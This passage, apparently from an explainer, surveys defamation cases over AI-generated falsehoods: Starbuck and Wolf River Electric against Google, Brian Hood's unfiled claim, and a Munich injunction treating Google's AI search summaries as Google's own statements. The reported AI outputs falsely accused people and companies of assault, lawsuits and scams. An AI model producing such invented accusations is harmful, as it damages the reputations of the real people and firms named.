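- **Starbuck v. Google:** Starbuck sued again over invented accusations of sexual assault. As Claims Journal (2026) also reported, Google failed in July 2026 to have the case ended early.
- **Wolf River Electric v. Google:** A solar company objected to a search summary that said a state attorney general was suing it. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to a state court without ruling on defamation.
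- **Brian Hood:** The mayor never sued.

The Regional Court of Munich went further, issuing a temporary injunction against Google after its AI search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the court treated the summaries, unlike ordinary search results, as Google's own statements. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost (2026). The claimants were companies, so the case doesn't settle what a developer owes a private person like Ilse under data protection law.
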